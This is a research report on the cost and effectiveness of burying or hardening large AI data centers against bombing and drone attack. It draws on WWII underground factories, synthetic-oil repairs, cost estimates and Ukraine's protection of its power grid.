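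| Site | Product | Floor planned | Floor finished | Time to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelwerk, Nordhausen | V-weapons and aircraft engines | Still expanding in 1945 | 111,000 m² | 4 to 5 months |
| Goldfisch, near Heidelberg | Aircraft engine parts | 46,000 m² usable | Utilities incomplete | About half a year |
| Porta Westfalica, upper tunnels | Radio tubes | – | 8,000 m² | 11 months |
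| Porta Westfalica, lower tunnels | Airframes, then lubricating oil | 14,000 m² | 6,500 m² | – |
| Kematen, Austria | Messerschmitt aircraft | 8,000 m² | 2,500 m² | Unfinished after 10 months |
| Kaufering and Mühldorf | Aircraft, in concrete bunkers | 186,000 m² | About half built | Never |

The first five reused or extended existing mines, quarries or tunnels, so none of the times shows how long it takes to dig a factory from scratch.

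The Survey also includes Messerschmitt's comparison of the underground plant at Kematen with a forest factory at Gauting. The forest factory took two months to build and cost 700,000 reichsmarks, while Kematen cost 4.1 million and was still incomplete after ten months. Per square meter of planned production space, Kematen cost nearly eight times as much. But Gauting lost 50 working hours a month to air raids, and Kematen lost none.

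Goldfisch, a Daimler-Benz plant in a gypsum mine, sheltered its machines from bombs but relied on exposed utilities. It used the local electricity supply, which failed often because bombers damaged the power stations. Its planned underground power source was never built, and its own water supply was never finished. Damp air threatened the precision tools, and cold drafts made the workers ill. On March 23, 1945, bombers attacking a nearby railway bridge damaged the plant's power cables, water plant and access road, but only shook loose a few rocks inside the mine. The managers concluded that an underground plant was "a hopeless undertaking" without its own power, water and underground transport.

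### Mittelwerk and its prisoners

Mittelwerk had about as much floor space as the reference cluster needs. It had two main tunnels, each about 1.7 km long and 11 meters wide, connected by 47 cross-tunnels. They lay under 43 to 61 meters of soft rock, which by the earlier estimates would probably stop a single modern GBU-57. Workers assembled V-2 rockets and V-1 flying bombs there, and the Junkers company made aircraft engines in the northern half.

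A company had started digging the tunnels in 1936, and Germany was using them to store fuel and other supplies. After British bombers hit the rocket research station at Peenemünde in August 1943, the High Command gave the tunnels to the V-weapon program. Crews began installing tools in September, and the plant produced its first rockets early in 1944 and was ready for full production in August. By the end of 1944 it was making roughly 600 to 850 rockets a month, depending on which records are right. Hitler had originally wanted 2,000 a month. Junkers lost three months of engine production when it moved.

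No one attacked the plant directly. The Survey thought that even a well-executed attack would have had only a temporary effect, but that bombing the power stations that supplied the plant, about 16 km away, would have interrupted production for a while. Mittelwerk eventually stopped because the railways collapsed and could no longer bring in parts or take the rockets to their launch sites.

The speed of the conversion depended on slave labor. About 6,000 prisoners worked on the V-weapons alongside 3,100 Germans, and the SS held about 20,000 people in the Mittelbau-Dora camp outside. In the first months, prisoners slept in the tunnels where others were working. Historians usually estimate that about 60,000 people passed through Mittelbau-Dora and its satellite camps, and that about 20,000 of them died from exhaustion, hunger, disease and executions. By comparison, V-2s killed about 2,700 people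 in the London area.

Forced labor also produced poor work. At Porta Westfalica, the SS made 1,200 to 1,400 people, mostly young Jewish women and girls from concentration camps, build radio tubes with equipment taken from the Philips factory in Eindhoven. The plan was to make 12,000 tubes a day, but according to Shepherd's *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*, the factory produced only 7,000 working tubes in total in early 1945. Dust and sabotage ruined many of the others. A state that buried a cluster today could use far better machinery and would need far fewer people, so these building times are a poor guide to whether it would build faster or slower.

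### Synthetic oil

Germany had little crude oil and made much of its fuel from coal. The main method, hydrogenation, combines coal with hydrogen under high pressure. According to BIOS, a British intelligence body, an official questioned after the war said hydrogenation supplied 3.4 million of the 7.1 million tons of oil Germany produced in 1943. Thirteen large plants made nearly all the aviation gasoline. Each was a network of pressure vessels, compressors and pipes that would have been hard to split into 20 small plants.

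American bombers began attacking the plants in earnest in May 1944:

| Monthly output, 1944 | Before the attacks | June | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fuel from synthetic plants | 316,000 tons | 107,000 tons | – | 17,000 tons |
| Aviation gasoline from synthetic plants | 175,000 tons | – | 30,000 tons | 5,000 tons |

In September 1944, as aviation gasoline almost disappeared, German factories delivered a record 3,375 fighters. The Survey couldn't establish what happened to most of them, but a shortage of fuel and trained pilots is one likely reason so few appeared in combat.

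Hitler's government put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of saving the oil industry, with first claim on workers and materials. He used up to 350,000 people to repair plants, disperse them and build new ones underground. The largest plant, Leuna, shows how the repairs went:

| Attacks in 1944 | Time until restart | Highest reported output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | About 10 days | Partial |
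| May 28 | 6 days | 75% in early July |
| July 7 | 2 days | 53% on July 19 |
| July 20 | 3 days | 35% on July 27 |
| July 28 to October 7 (seven attacks) | 11 weeks from the first | 28% on November 20 |

Repair crews became very fast, but each repair restored less of the plant than the one before. The repair formula used earlier for a buried cluster omits this decline because it assumes that every repair restores full output. Leuna averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

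This took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs. Only about 15% of the bombs dropped in the whole oil campaign hit their specific targets, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*. An air force with guided weapons would need far fewer bombs.

The damage spread to other industries. Leuna supplied hydrogen to the largest synthetic rubber plant, which had to stop when Leuna did. The oil plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen for explosives and fertilizer, and monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000.

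Geilenberg's underground plants were still incomplete when the war ended. The lower tunnels at Porta Westfalica went to an oil company only in August 1944, three months after the attacks began. Any new plant had to be large, and its builders competed with Leuna's repair crews for workers and steel.

### Corsham and Japan

Britain built a very large underground factory that was nearly useless. After German bombers hit the Bristol Aeroplane Company's works in 1940, the government took over a stone mine at Corsham, in Wiltshire. By the usual figures, the factory had about 300,000 square meters of floor, cost about £12 million and made slightly more than 500 aircraft engines by 1945, which is about £23,000 of construction per engine. The work took much longer than planned, and by the time the factory opened in 1943, German bombers were much less of a threat.

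Japan waited even longer than Germany to disperse its factories, because its armed forces needed so many aircraft that the factories couldn't pause to move. When American bombers began hitting aircraft engine plants in November 1944, Japan dispersed the plants in a hurry, before the tunnels, roads and power connections were ready. Bombs destroyed many airframe plants before they had finished moving. By July 1945, engine production was at 25% of its 1944 peak and airframe production at 40%. Shortages of special steels had begun to reduce engine output before the move.

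Storage was much easier to protect. The Survey found that 97% of Japan's stocks of guns, ammunition and other military supplies were safe in underground or dispersed depots.

Japan's war production also suffered from the loss of imports. The Survey estimated that this loss alone would have left production 40 to 50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945. Plants that were never bombed had already fallen to 54% of peak output.

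Since 2022, Ukraine has spread much of its drone production over many small workshops, as Germany did with its forest factories, but more successfully. Drones are easier to build this way than fighter aircraft, although Ukrainian makers have relied heavily on Chinese parts.

### The Survey's verdict and its critics

The Survey concluded that Germany never got a substantial part of its war production underground and that going underground was "highly questionable" as an escape from unrestricted bombing. It reached much the same conclusion about camouflage, smoke screens and dispersal, which helped somewhat but were not really effective without control of the air.

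This is a fair summary of what happened, but weaker evidence that burial can't work. Most of the underground plants started late and lacked basic utilities. Mittelwerk started earlier, in existing tunnels, and kept producing until the railways failed. Prisoners died to keep it running, but the rock and the layout worked as planned.

The Survey also thought the Allies had overlooked a good target in the German power grid. They never attacked it systematically, partly because they assumed that one region could easily replace power lost in another. The Survey found that this was wrong and that destroying 45 of the larger power stations would have removed almost 40% of capacity. By its figures, Germany had roughly 22 GW of capacity, and the reference cluster would have used more than 4% of that.

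Critics have disputed how impartial the Survey was. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of its directors, had to fight to publish his findings without changes that would have obscured the main points, according to the Wikipedia article *Strategic Bombing Survey (Europe)*. The historian Gian Gentile later argued that the air force's own ideas about bombing shaped the questions the Survey asked. The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks it underrated the British raids on the Ruhr in 1943, which in his view stopped the growth of German arms production for months. These disputes affect how much credit each campaign deserves, but they matter less for underground plants, because *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* (Meilinger, 2011) also describes failures that spread through the whole economy, and those failures affected the tunnels too.

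### What carries over to computing

A training cluster's power and cooling systems are large, fixed and full of pipes, like an oil plant. If repairs at a bombed cluster went like those at Leuna, the owner could restart within days and still lose most of the year's output. But with enough spare coolers and generators, the owner could probably restore more capacity after each attack than Leuna's crews did.

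The racks are more like aircraft parts. They are standard units that trucks can carry to another site with power and cooling. After the first raids on ball-bearing factories, Germany seized the stocks held by manufacturers, dealers and large users, and found a surprisingly large number of bearings. A government could similarly seize GPUs from commercial data centers.

But racks, which consist almost entirely of electronics, are probably more fragile than machine tools. The Survey found that heavy presses and lathes often survived under tons of rubble, while fire easily destroyed their motors and electrical controls.

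Dispersal should also suit computing better than aircraft production, because sites don't have to ship half-finished products to each other. Ten sites of 100 MW could each train a separate model of about the largest size so far. If all ten worked on one model, they would have to exchange updates constantly. For a model with 10 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, a full set of updates is 20 terabytes. One pair of optical fibers carrying 20 terabits per second could send that in 8 seconds, and a cable can hold hundreds of pairs. Crews can repair a cut cable or reroute its traffic much more easily than they can rebuild a rail network. The UAE's plan to spread 4 GW over several sites relies on the same advantage.

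If it ran on diesel, the reference cluster would burn nearly as much fuel in a month, by weight, as the aviation gasoline that all of Germany's synthetic plants made in April 1944. A cluster that relied on diesel deliveries would need road and rail as badly as any German factory did. Even 100 MW sites would be harder to hide than sheds in a forest because of the heat they give off.

Most countries also depend on foreign chips, as Japan depended on foreign ore and oil. Japan entered the war with seven months' supply of bauxite, the ore for aluminum, and used up nearly all of it. Chips last much longer. At the failure rate assumed for a siege, a cut-off cluster could keep most of its computing power for several years, although it would fall behind rivals that could still buy newer chips. If an attack destroyed the racks, no domestic factory could replace them, whereas Germany made its own machine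 tools and ball bearings throughout the war.

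## What hardening adds to the cost

Putting the reference cluster underground would probably add about $3 billion to its $30 billion cost if it only needed protection against drones and ordinary bombs. Adding shock protection, an underground power plant and supplies for a siege could raise the extra cost to about $14 billion. Digging is a small part of either sum, and a year of delay could cost more than the $3 billion for basic protection.

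### What a gigawatt costs on the surface

Epoch AI currently assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility connections. The reference cluster has 714 to 833 MW of IT power, so it would cost $27 to $32 billion, or roughly $20 billion for computers and $10 billion for everything else.

The research firm Bernstein arrived at $35 billion per gigawatt and split it more finely, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*:

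| Item | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Switches, network cards and cables | about 10% | $3.5 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Backup batteries and their electronics | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Other server parts, storage, buildings and the rest | about 32% | $11 billion |

The generators, transformers and cooling equipment, which usually stand outdoors, make up only about 15% of the cost. An attacker can therefore stop $35 billion of machinery by wrecking about $5 billion of it.

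The figures usually quoted for Abilene and Stargate UAE should be read with care. Epoch AI's $32 billion figure for Abilene covers both construction and computers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a newer figure of $31.2 billion for 824 MW, but this is the model's cost per watt multiplied by the site's power, so it can't be used to check the model.

Company figures for Abilene are higher than the estimates from Epoch AI's model. The developer, Crusoe (2025), announced a $15 billion joint venture to fund the 1.2 GW site. Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025) puts Oracle's chip purchase for the site at around $40 billion. Together that is $55 billion, or $46 billion per gigawatt of total power. For the site's 824 MW of IT power, the model estimates only about $10 billion for construction and $21 billion for computers. Most of the gap is in the chips. Either they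 cost more than the model assumes, or Oracle's order covered more chips than it installed at Abilene.

The Straits Times gives a cost of $30 billion for the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE. But *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives "more than $30 billion" for the whole 5 GW campus, up from about $20 billion in early 2025. Neither article says whether the chips are included. At $30 billion, the full campus would cost $6 billion per gigawatt, about half of what Epoch AI allows for buildings and utilities alone, so it is more plausible that the figure covers only the first gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives a model-based projection of $37.9 billion for that gigawatt.

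Newer chips may raise the total cost, which would make the cost of hardening smaller by comparison. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026) reports that Nvidia earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from its Grace Blackwell generation and expects about $40 billion from Vera Rubin. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion for a complete Vera Rubin gigawatt. About $32 billion of that is for 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, which leaves $15 billion for the rest.

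### Published estimates of the premium

ServerNews reports that Denis Patrikeev of the Russian firm iKS-Consulting expects a buried data center to cost 30 to 40% more to build than a surface one of similar capacity and reliability. The extra money would go to mining work, waterproofing and ventilation. If "build" excludes the servers, as it usually does when a company rents out space, the premium on the reference cluster is $3 to $4 billion. If it includes them, the premium is $9 to $12 billion. The larger figure is hard to explain because GPUs cost the same underground as on the surface.

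One proposal would put backup data centers in the coal pits of Russia's Kuzbass region, where the governor imagined a building extending 12 to 16 floors down. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, told another Russian outlet that such projects would cost several times as much as ordinary ones. According to Lenta.ru, he thought they would suit customers willing to pay two to five times the normal price for services. He pointed to groundwater, staff housing, and the difficulty of bringing in power and fiber. Some of those costs come from the remote location and would also apply to a data center on the surface.

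Maxim Lagutin, founder of the consultancy B-152, told the Moskva news agency that underground data centers were realistic but probably not worth the money. He gave no cost figure.

The rise of up to 10% that The Insider reported for Russia's protective measures is in customers' prices, not construction costs. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large American AI site costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, or about $7 billion for the reference cluster. A tenth of that, $0.7 billion a year, would repay an investment of about $5.5 billion. Netting costs far less, so the 10% is probably a better guide to costs for small Russian operators than for a gigawatt of GPUs.

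Singapore's Jurong oil caverns are the most useful precedent because they were built. According to Lim, the prime minister said in 2014 that they had cost about 30% more per unit of storage than putting the tanks on reclaimed land. The premium for a data center could be higher, because reclaimed land is itself expensive and an oil cavern needs neither server halls nor a gigawatt of cooling. Singapore's extra spending bought land as well as safety, since the caverns freed about 60 hectares on the surface, according to JTC's *A sight to behold*.

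At least one company claims that building underground would save money in the long run. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes the company's plan to run up to 1,000 MW of computers on 30 acres (12 hectares) without grid power or city water. The company also says the design would be easier to permit. Nobody has built one yet, so these claims are untested. The company hopes to sign its first deals in Virginia in 2027.

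### The premium item by item

Amberg Engineering lists an estimated cost of S$950 million for the first phase at Jurong, about US$750 million at 2014 exchange rates. That is $250 per cubic meter of rock removed, or about $500 per cubic meter of usable storage. The higher figure suits the reference cluster better because it includes the extra digging for access. At that rate, a million cubic meters of halls would cost $0.5 billion.

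The low case below assumes good rock, a hillside next to a fjord or deep lake, and backup generators moved into the tunnels. The high case assumes bad rock, twice the volume at $1,000 per cubic meter, and 90 days of supplies. The unit prices are rough assumptions, except for the excavation price and Bernstein's equipment costs.

| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Excavation and rock support | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
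| Lining, waterproofing and drains | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Blast doors, valves and smoke extraction | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Shock mounts | None | $0.8 billion |
| Protected and spare cooling | $0.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Protected power and spare transformers | $1.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Diesel and its storage | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Spare computer parts | None | $1.2 billion |
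| **Total** | **$2.7 billion** | **$13.8 billion** |
| Share of the $30 billion cluster | 9% | 46% |
| Share of the $10 billion for everything but computers | 27% | 138% |

The lining covers the 450,000 square meters of wall, floor and ceiling in the 77 streets, at $300 per square meter in the low case and $2,000 in the high case. The shock mounts are the 830 sprung platforms described earlier, which cost $1 million each. For cooling, the low case adds half of Bernstein's normal budget for spare capacity, and the high case adds twice that budget for a second, hardened system.

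Power is the largest item in both cases. The low case covers half a set of spare transformers and digging a hall for the engines. The high case includes a full spare set and a new underground plant of 1,080 MW at $2,500 per kilowatt. Diesel is priced at $1,200 per tonne, and the low case includes 30 days of it. The low case has no budget for computer parts because the owner may already have enough spare trays in the racks.

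The low total is close to Patrikeev's 30 to 40% if that figure is a share of construction cost excluding servers. In the high case, construction costs 2.4 times as much as on the surface, which is closer to Murtazin's "several times". The two analysts may disagree less than they seem to, because Patrikeev could be thinking of a plain bunker and Murtazin of a difficult site far from power lines.

Either total could easily turn out too low. *Minister Lim Hng Kiang at the Ground-breaking Ceremony* gives a planned cost of S$700 million and a planned opening in 2011 for Jurong's first phase. The later estimate was 36% higher, and the last caverns opened in 2017. A 36% overrun on everything except the stocks would add about $4 billion to the high case and just under $1 billion to the low one.

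### What a year of delay costs

In good rock, the buried cluster would take two to three and a half years to build, so it might well open a year later than a surface site. The developer could rent a gigawatt elsewhere in the meantime, if one were available. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* cites Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, for rents of $10 to $15 million a year per megawatt with chips included, or $10 to $15 billion for the gigawatt. Owning a gigawatt would have cost about $7 billion for the year, most of which the owner doesn't pay while the halls are empty. The net loss is about $3 to $8 billion, or 6 to 16 times the low-case excavation bill.

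The loss would be much larger if AI computing is as profitable as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested in August. According to SiliconANGLE, Huang said he had "heard the other day" that $50 billion data centers now earn back their cost in less than a year. If so, losing a year would cost more than the cluster itself. But Huang was repeating a secondhand claim, and his company sells the chips.

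The worst mistake would be to buy the chips on the normal schedule and leave them in storage. Epoch AI's model spreads the cost of servers, with interest, over their working life, which comes to 24% of the purchase price per year. At that rate, storing about $21 billion of hardware for a year would waste roughly $5 billion.

Waiting to buy chips has an advantage, because later chips do more work per watt. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports an Epoch AI finding that performance per chip has grown 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE implies a similar gain. The first 200 MW, due in December 2026, should have the computing capacity of 253,000 H100 chips. The other 800 MW, due by January 2028, should have that of about 1.77 million, or 1.75 times as much per megawatt.

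If the buried cluster opened a year late with chips 1.75 times as powerful, it would overtake the surface cluster's total output after t years, counted from the surface cluster's opening:

1.75 × (t − 1) = t, so t ≈ 2.3

The buried site would catch up about 16 months after it opened, provided the surface owner kept its old chips. How much the later buyer saves depends on prices. Epoch AI treats the cost per watt as nearly flat, but Nvidia's figures rise by 60% from Grace Blackwell to Vera Rubin. At those prices, the later buyer gets 75% more computing for 60% more money, or only about 9% more computing per dollar.

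A late buyer might also struggle to get chips at all. Huang expects shortages to last at least through Nvidia's fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028, and memory prices are still rising. The owner should probably sign the order before digging starts and schedule delivery for when the halls are ready.

None of this helps much in a race. At the rate Epoch AI found, the record for computing capacity at one site grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even with better chips, a buried cluster that opened a year later than a surface one would be about half as large relative to the record. The developer could keep up by renting clusters, but those would be exposed to attack.

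Opening the site in stages would recover some of the lost time. Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Abilene was running by late September 2025, 16 months after land clearing began, and the eighth by November 2026. By then, the earlier buildings had done as much work as the full site does in 143 days. A bunker could also open street by street if crews kept the blasting well away from the finished halls.

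### Other ways to spend the money

A second gigawatt on the surface costs about $30 billion, far more than hardening the first one. But a developer that wants more computing anyway can train models on it until an attack, and so gets the protection nearly free. A reserve site with power and cooling but no computers costs about $10 billion, less than the high case. If the racks survive an attack, the owner could truck them there, as Yandex did on a small scale.

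Air defense is cheaper still. The usual estimates put a Patriot battery with its missiles at roughly $1.1 billion, or about 40% of the low case. But each interceptor costs around $4 million, while an Iranian-type attack drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, so a defender needs guns and jammers against such drones.

Those drone prices are the best argument for burial. Ten drones cost at most half a million dollars, and they could idle an ordinary site for months. Against a site under 80 meters of rock, the attacker needs heavy bombers and weapons like the GBU-57, which public estimates put anywhere from about $4 million to $20 million each. Fourteen of them would cost at most $280 million, still much less than the defender spent on the bunker. The defender never wins on price, but very few attackers own a B-2. (Striking the cluster's outdoor coolers remains cheap, which is why the low case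 puts its money into a fjord and spare equipment.)

Insurance can pay for damage but can't prevent it. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, and it's hard to imagine insurers covering $30 billion of property at one site near a conflict. Even if they did, the owner would still have to wait for replacement chips.

### Who would pay

Whether hardening is worth the cost depends on how likely an attack is. Epoch AI converts the cost of a facility into equal yearly payments of about 13% of the purchase price. Dividing the yearly payment for hardening by the loss it would prevent gives the yearly probability of attack at which hardening breaks even. The table counts a year's delay as a $5 billion loss. It compares an attack that destroys the whole cluster, a loss of $30 billion, with one that wrecks the outdoor equipment and stops work for about half a year, a loss of perhaps $10 billion.

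| | Cost per year | Break-even, $30 billion loss | Break-even, $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | $0.35 billion | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Low case, one year late | $1.0 billion | 3.3% | 10% |
| High case | $1.8 billion | 6% | 18% |
| High case, one year late | $2.4 billion | 8% | 24% |

These thresholds assume that hardening prevents the entire loss. If it prevents half, they double.

A company building in Texas would need to expect a serious attack at least once every 80 years or so to justify even the low case with no delay. Few boards are likely to expect that, and those that do might think a war would ruin their business anyway. In the Gulf, three data centers were hit or damaged in one month, so the low case looks sensible there, as does protecting only part of the site, which costs far less.

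The high case needs a government to fund it. Its $13.8 billion cost is about the price of one of America's newest aircraft carriers, which a great power can justify if it thinks a rival's lead in AI would be a disaster. Such a state would put its losses far above $30 billion, which would lower the break-even probability. With a loss of $300 billion, for example, the break-even probability for the high case with delay would fall to 0.8% a year.

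China could build a hardened data center more cheaply than the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the construction cost of a 400 MW data center at about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. The difference is $4 billion per gigawatt, more than the entire added cost of hardening in the low case, so China could bury a gigawatt and still spend less on construction than an American company does on the surface. Its chips would offset some of that advantage, because Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses much more power than Nvidia's for the same work, and the heat from every extra megawatt has to be removed from the mountain.

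## Protecting only weights, spares and core networking

An owner who can't justify burying a gigawatt data center could bury only what is small, costly or slow to replace, and leave the racks and coolers on the surface. A vault for the model weights, a few transformers, network spares and a small computing hall would need less than 2% of the reference cluster's floor space and cost roughly $0.5 billion. It would save the weights and shorten the recovery, but a large training run would still stop during an attack.

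### How small the model is

A model with 2 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 4 terabytes (TB). A checkpoint is larger because it also includes other data needed to restart training. In a common setup, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy, 8 for two running averages that steer the updates, and 2 for the latest correction. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 32 TB for the whole checkpoint.

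The largest data center drives hold over 100 TB, so three such checkpoints fit on one drive. A checkpoint of the 10-trillion-parameter model that Musk described would take up 160 TB.

A 400-gigabit-per-second link can send a 32 TB checkpoint in about 11 minutes, so an owner who saves one every half hour could copy each to a vault in another mountain. The vault should also keep several older versions, in case an intruder or a faulty chip has corrupted the newest one.

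Each vault that holds a copy of the weights is also another place to steal the model from. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls a checkpoint "a portable copy of the model" and recommends strict controls on who can read or change it. The owner could encrypt the copies and keep the keys elsewhere, but if the keys were lost, the copies would be unusable.

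Code takes up much less space than a checkpoint. Thirty trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text fill about 120 TB at 4 bytes each. Images and video could push the total into petabytes, which would still fit in a rack or two of drives.

### What else belongs in the vault

The table lists what to protect, in rough order of how much recovery each square meter of vault buys.

| Item | Amount | Floor space | Time to replace | If it is lost |
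|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | 10 checkpoints, 320 TB | One shelf | A new training run | Up to three months of work is gone |
| Code and training data | Up to a few petabytes | 1 or 2 racks | Months or years | The run can't continue as planned |
| Large transformers | 4 | 500 m² | 1 to 4 years | A site on grid power stays dark |
| Core switches and optical links | 2,000 switches | 500 m² | Several months (assumed) | The halls can't train one model together |
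| Pumps | One spare set | 200 m² | Several months (assumed) | Cooling stops |
| Spare chips | 50,000 GPUs | 3,500 m² | Six months or more | The site has less computing power |

Transformers have the best-documented lead times. In mid-2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 weeks for the kind that connects a generator to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025). In January 2026, the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, put the wait at up to 40 months (S&P Global, *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand*, 2026). In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

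Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts lead times at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. It forecasts a lot of new manufacturing capacity in 2026, but a war could easily make supply worse. Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026) cites a Johns Hopkins study that projects a U.S. transformer shortfall of almost 15% over the next four years if demand stays high, and about 25% if trade breaks down. The researchers also want more standardized designs, so that one transformer can stand in for another. An owner with several sites could then share a few spares among them.

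Four large spares might cost $10 million each, which is very little for insurance against a two-year wait. (A site that generates its own power at medium voltage can do without them.)

The switches take up more room. A three-layer network of 128-port switches can connect about 524,000 GPUs, with 4,096 switches in the top layer, or core. Storing half that number as spares would be enough to reconnect every GPU, at half the normal bandwidth between distant racks. By Bernstein's figures, they would cost at most $0.35 billion. Burying the core switches that are in use looks like a bad idea, because half a million links would have to run through the tunnel entrance, where one bomb could cut them.

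Although spare GPUs are expensive and hard to buy, the owner would do better to keep them running at another site than to store them in a vault. A tenth of the cluster's GPUs costs about $2 billion and would lose nearly $0.5 billion of value a year in storage. Ordinary failures require far fewer spares, and those may already be in the racks.

Without the chips, the vault needs about 1,300 square meters of floor space, which means excavating 13,000 cubic meters of rock. At the excavation rate of the Gjøvik ice hall, one crew could do that in less than a month. The spoil would come to 1,300 truckloads instead of 100,000, so a rival might never notice the work.

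### Keeping, using and training the model

A state might want to preserve a model through an attack, keep using it afterward, or keep training it. Preserving it takes a storage drive and hardly any power. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes a small buried data center.

One current Nvidia rack has about 20 TB of fast memory, enough to hold the 2-trillion-parameter model. VentureBeat lists the rack's speed as 1.44 exaflops, or 1.44 billion billion operations per second, in 4-bit arithmetic. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 trillion in total. If the rack reaches a tenth of its rated speed, then:

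tokens per second = 0.1 × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹²) = 36,000

One rack is enough for 720 AI agents at 50 tokens per second each. Running 10,000 agents at once would take 14 racks, or about 2 MW with cooling and other overhead. This estimate is probably too high, since many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the newer Rubin rack is two and a half times as fast.

Fordow is a fair precedent for a site as small as 2 MW, which would burn about 10 tonnes of diesel a day. Cheyenne Mountain's heat-sink reservoir could absorb the heat of these computers for 12 days, compared with 36 minutes for the reference cluster.

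Such a site would be much too small to train a frontier model from scratch. A run that takes 90 days at 100 MW would take about 12 years at 2 MW. The site could still adapt the saved model to new tasks, which needs far less computation.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites of this kind, but for a different threat. They protect a trained model against theft, manipulation and misuse by the most capable states. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for moving data between the parts. RAND thinks such sites are possible with today's technology and recommends them for national security and emergency response, but not for general use, because they have few connections, fixed software and restricted access.

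RAND's design protects against spies and saboteurs, not bombs. It should combine well with a bunker, which also has few cables and few visitors. But the two conflict over repairs, because a besieged crew may need to change the software or bring in parts at short notice, which RAND's rules are meant to prevent. The UAE may also end up hardening only some of its facilities, as it is considering mountain sites for military and other sensitive data but not for the whole campus.

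### Graded protection for the rest

Everything outside the vault can still have some protection. The best evidence comes from Ukraine's power grid, where builders use three levels. Sandbags and stone-filled cages stop fragments, concrete boxes around the transformers stop drones, and much larger structures are supposed to stop a single missile.

The concrete boxes have worked well. By October 15, 2025, Ukraine had lost one large transformer across 74 protected sites, to a direct hit from a heavy missile, an energy researcher said in Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025). The 98% counts sites rather than attacks, so it isn't the chance of surviving a hit. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal gave better evidence, saying that some boxes had withstood up to 20 Shahed drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers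 even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026). But Russia's drones, which used to carry 40 to 50 kg of explosive, can now carry up to 90 kg, a Ukrainian official told 112.ua. The official also described an attack that damaged an anti-drone net but left the concrete behind it intact.

Protection against missiles seems less certain. *Ілюзія захисту* (Dunina, 2026) reports that experts criticized Shmyhal's claims about protecting the grid from them. By August 2026 Ukraine was building underground structures at two substations in Zaporizhzhia, near the front, so the authorities there apparently don't think boxes are enough (Aris, 2026, *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*).

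Ukraine didn't have to protect every transformer. By November 2025, the grid operator had built concrete shelters around more than 70 of its 160 to 180 large ones. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025) quotes the operator's former head saying that these cover all or almost all consumption, because the transformers can carry two to three times what the country uses. A data center normally has much less spare capacity, so its owner would have to shelter every transformer or buy extra ones. Each shelter costs less than one Patriot missile, according to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*. Ukrainian News notes that the equipment has to be off while crews build around it, so the shelters are best built before the cluster opens.

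Boxes would suit the cluster's transformers, pumps and switchgear, but not its radiators, which need 41,000 cubic meters of open air per second. The owner has to rely on nets, spacing and spare units for the radiators. A net should hang several meters in front of the equipment so that a drone explodes away from it.

Spacing the halls 50 meters apart would also keep most missiles from wrecking more than one. A 90 kg charge wrecks ordinary walls from a little under 30 meters away, and a 500 kg missile warhead does so from about 50 meters. Fragments fly farther, so blast walls between the halls are useful. The extra cable length shouldn't matter much, since a training cluster could probably tolerate distances of about a kilometer.

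Some ordinary data centers already have fairly strong shells. In *Пора исследовать методы выведения ЦОД из строя и их защиты* (2026), the Russian military commentator Aleksei Ramm notes that many have a second set of walls and roofs around the server rooms. In *Хоть под землю провались* (Konik, 2026), the editor of the trade publication ComNews praises a Belarusian data center from 2016 with outer walls 40 cm thick and concrete roof slabs at least as thick, and compares it to a bunker. The comparison overstates the strength of the walls, which are made of aerated concrete, a light insulating material much weaker than ordinary concrete.

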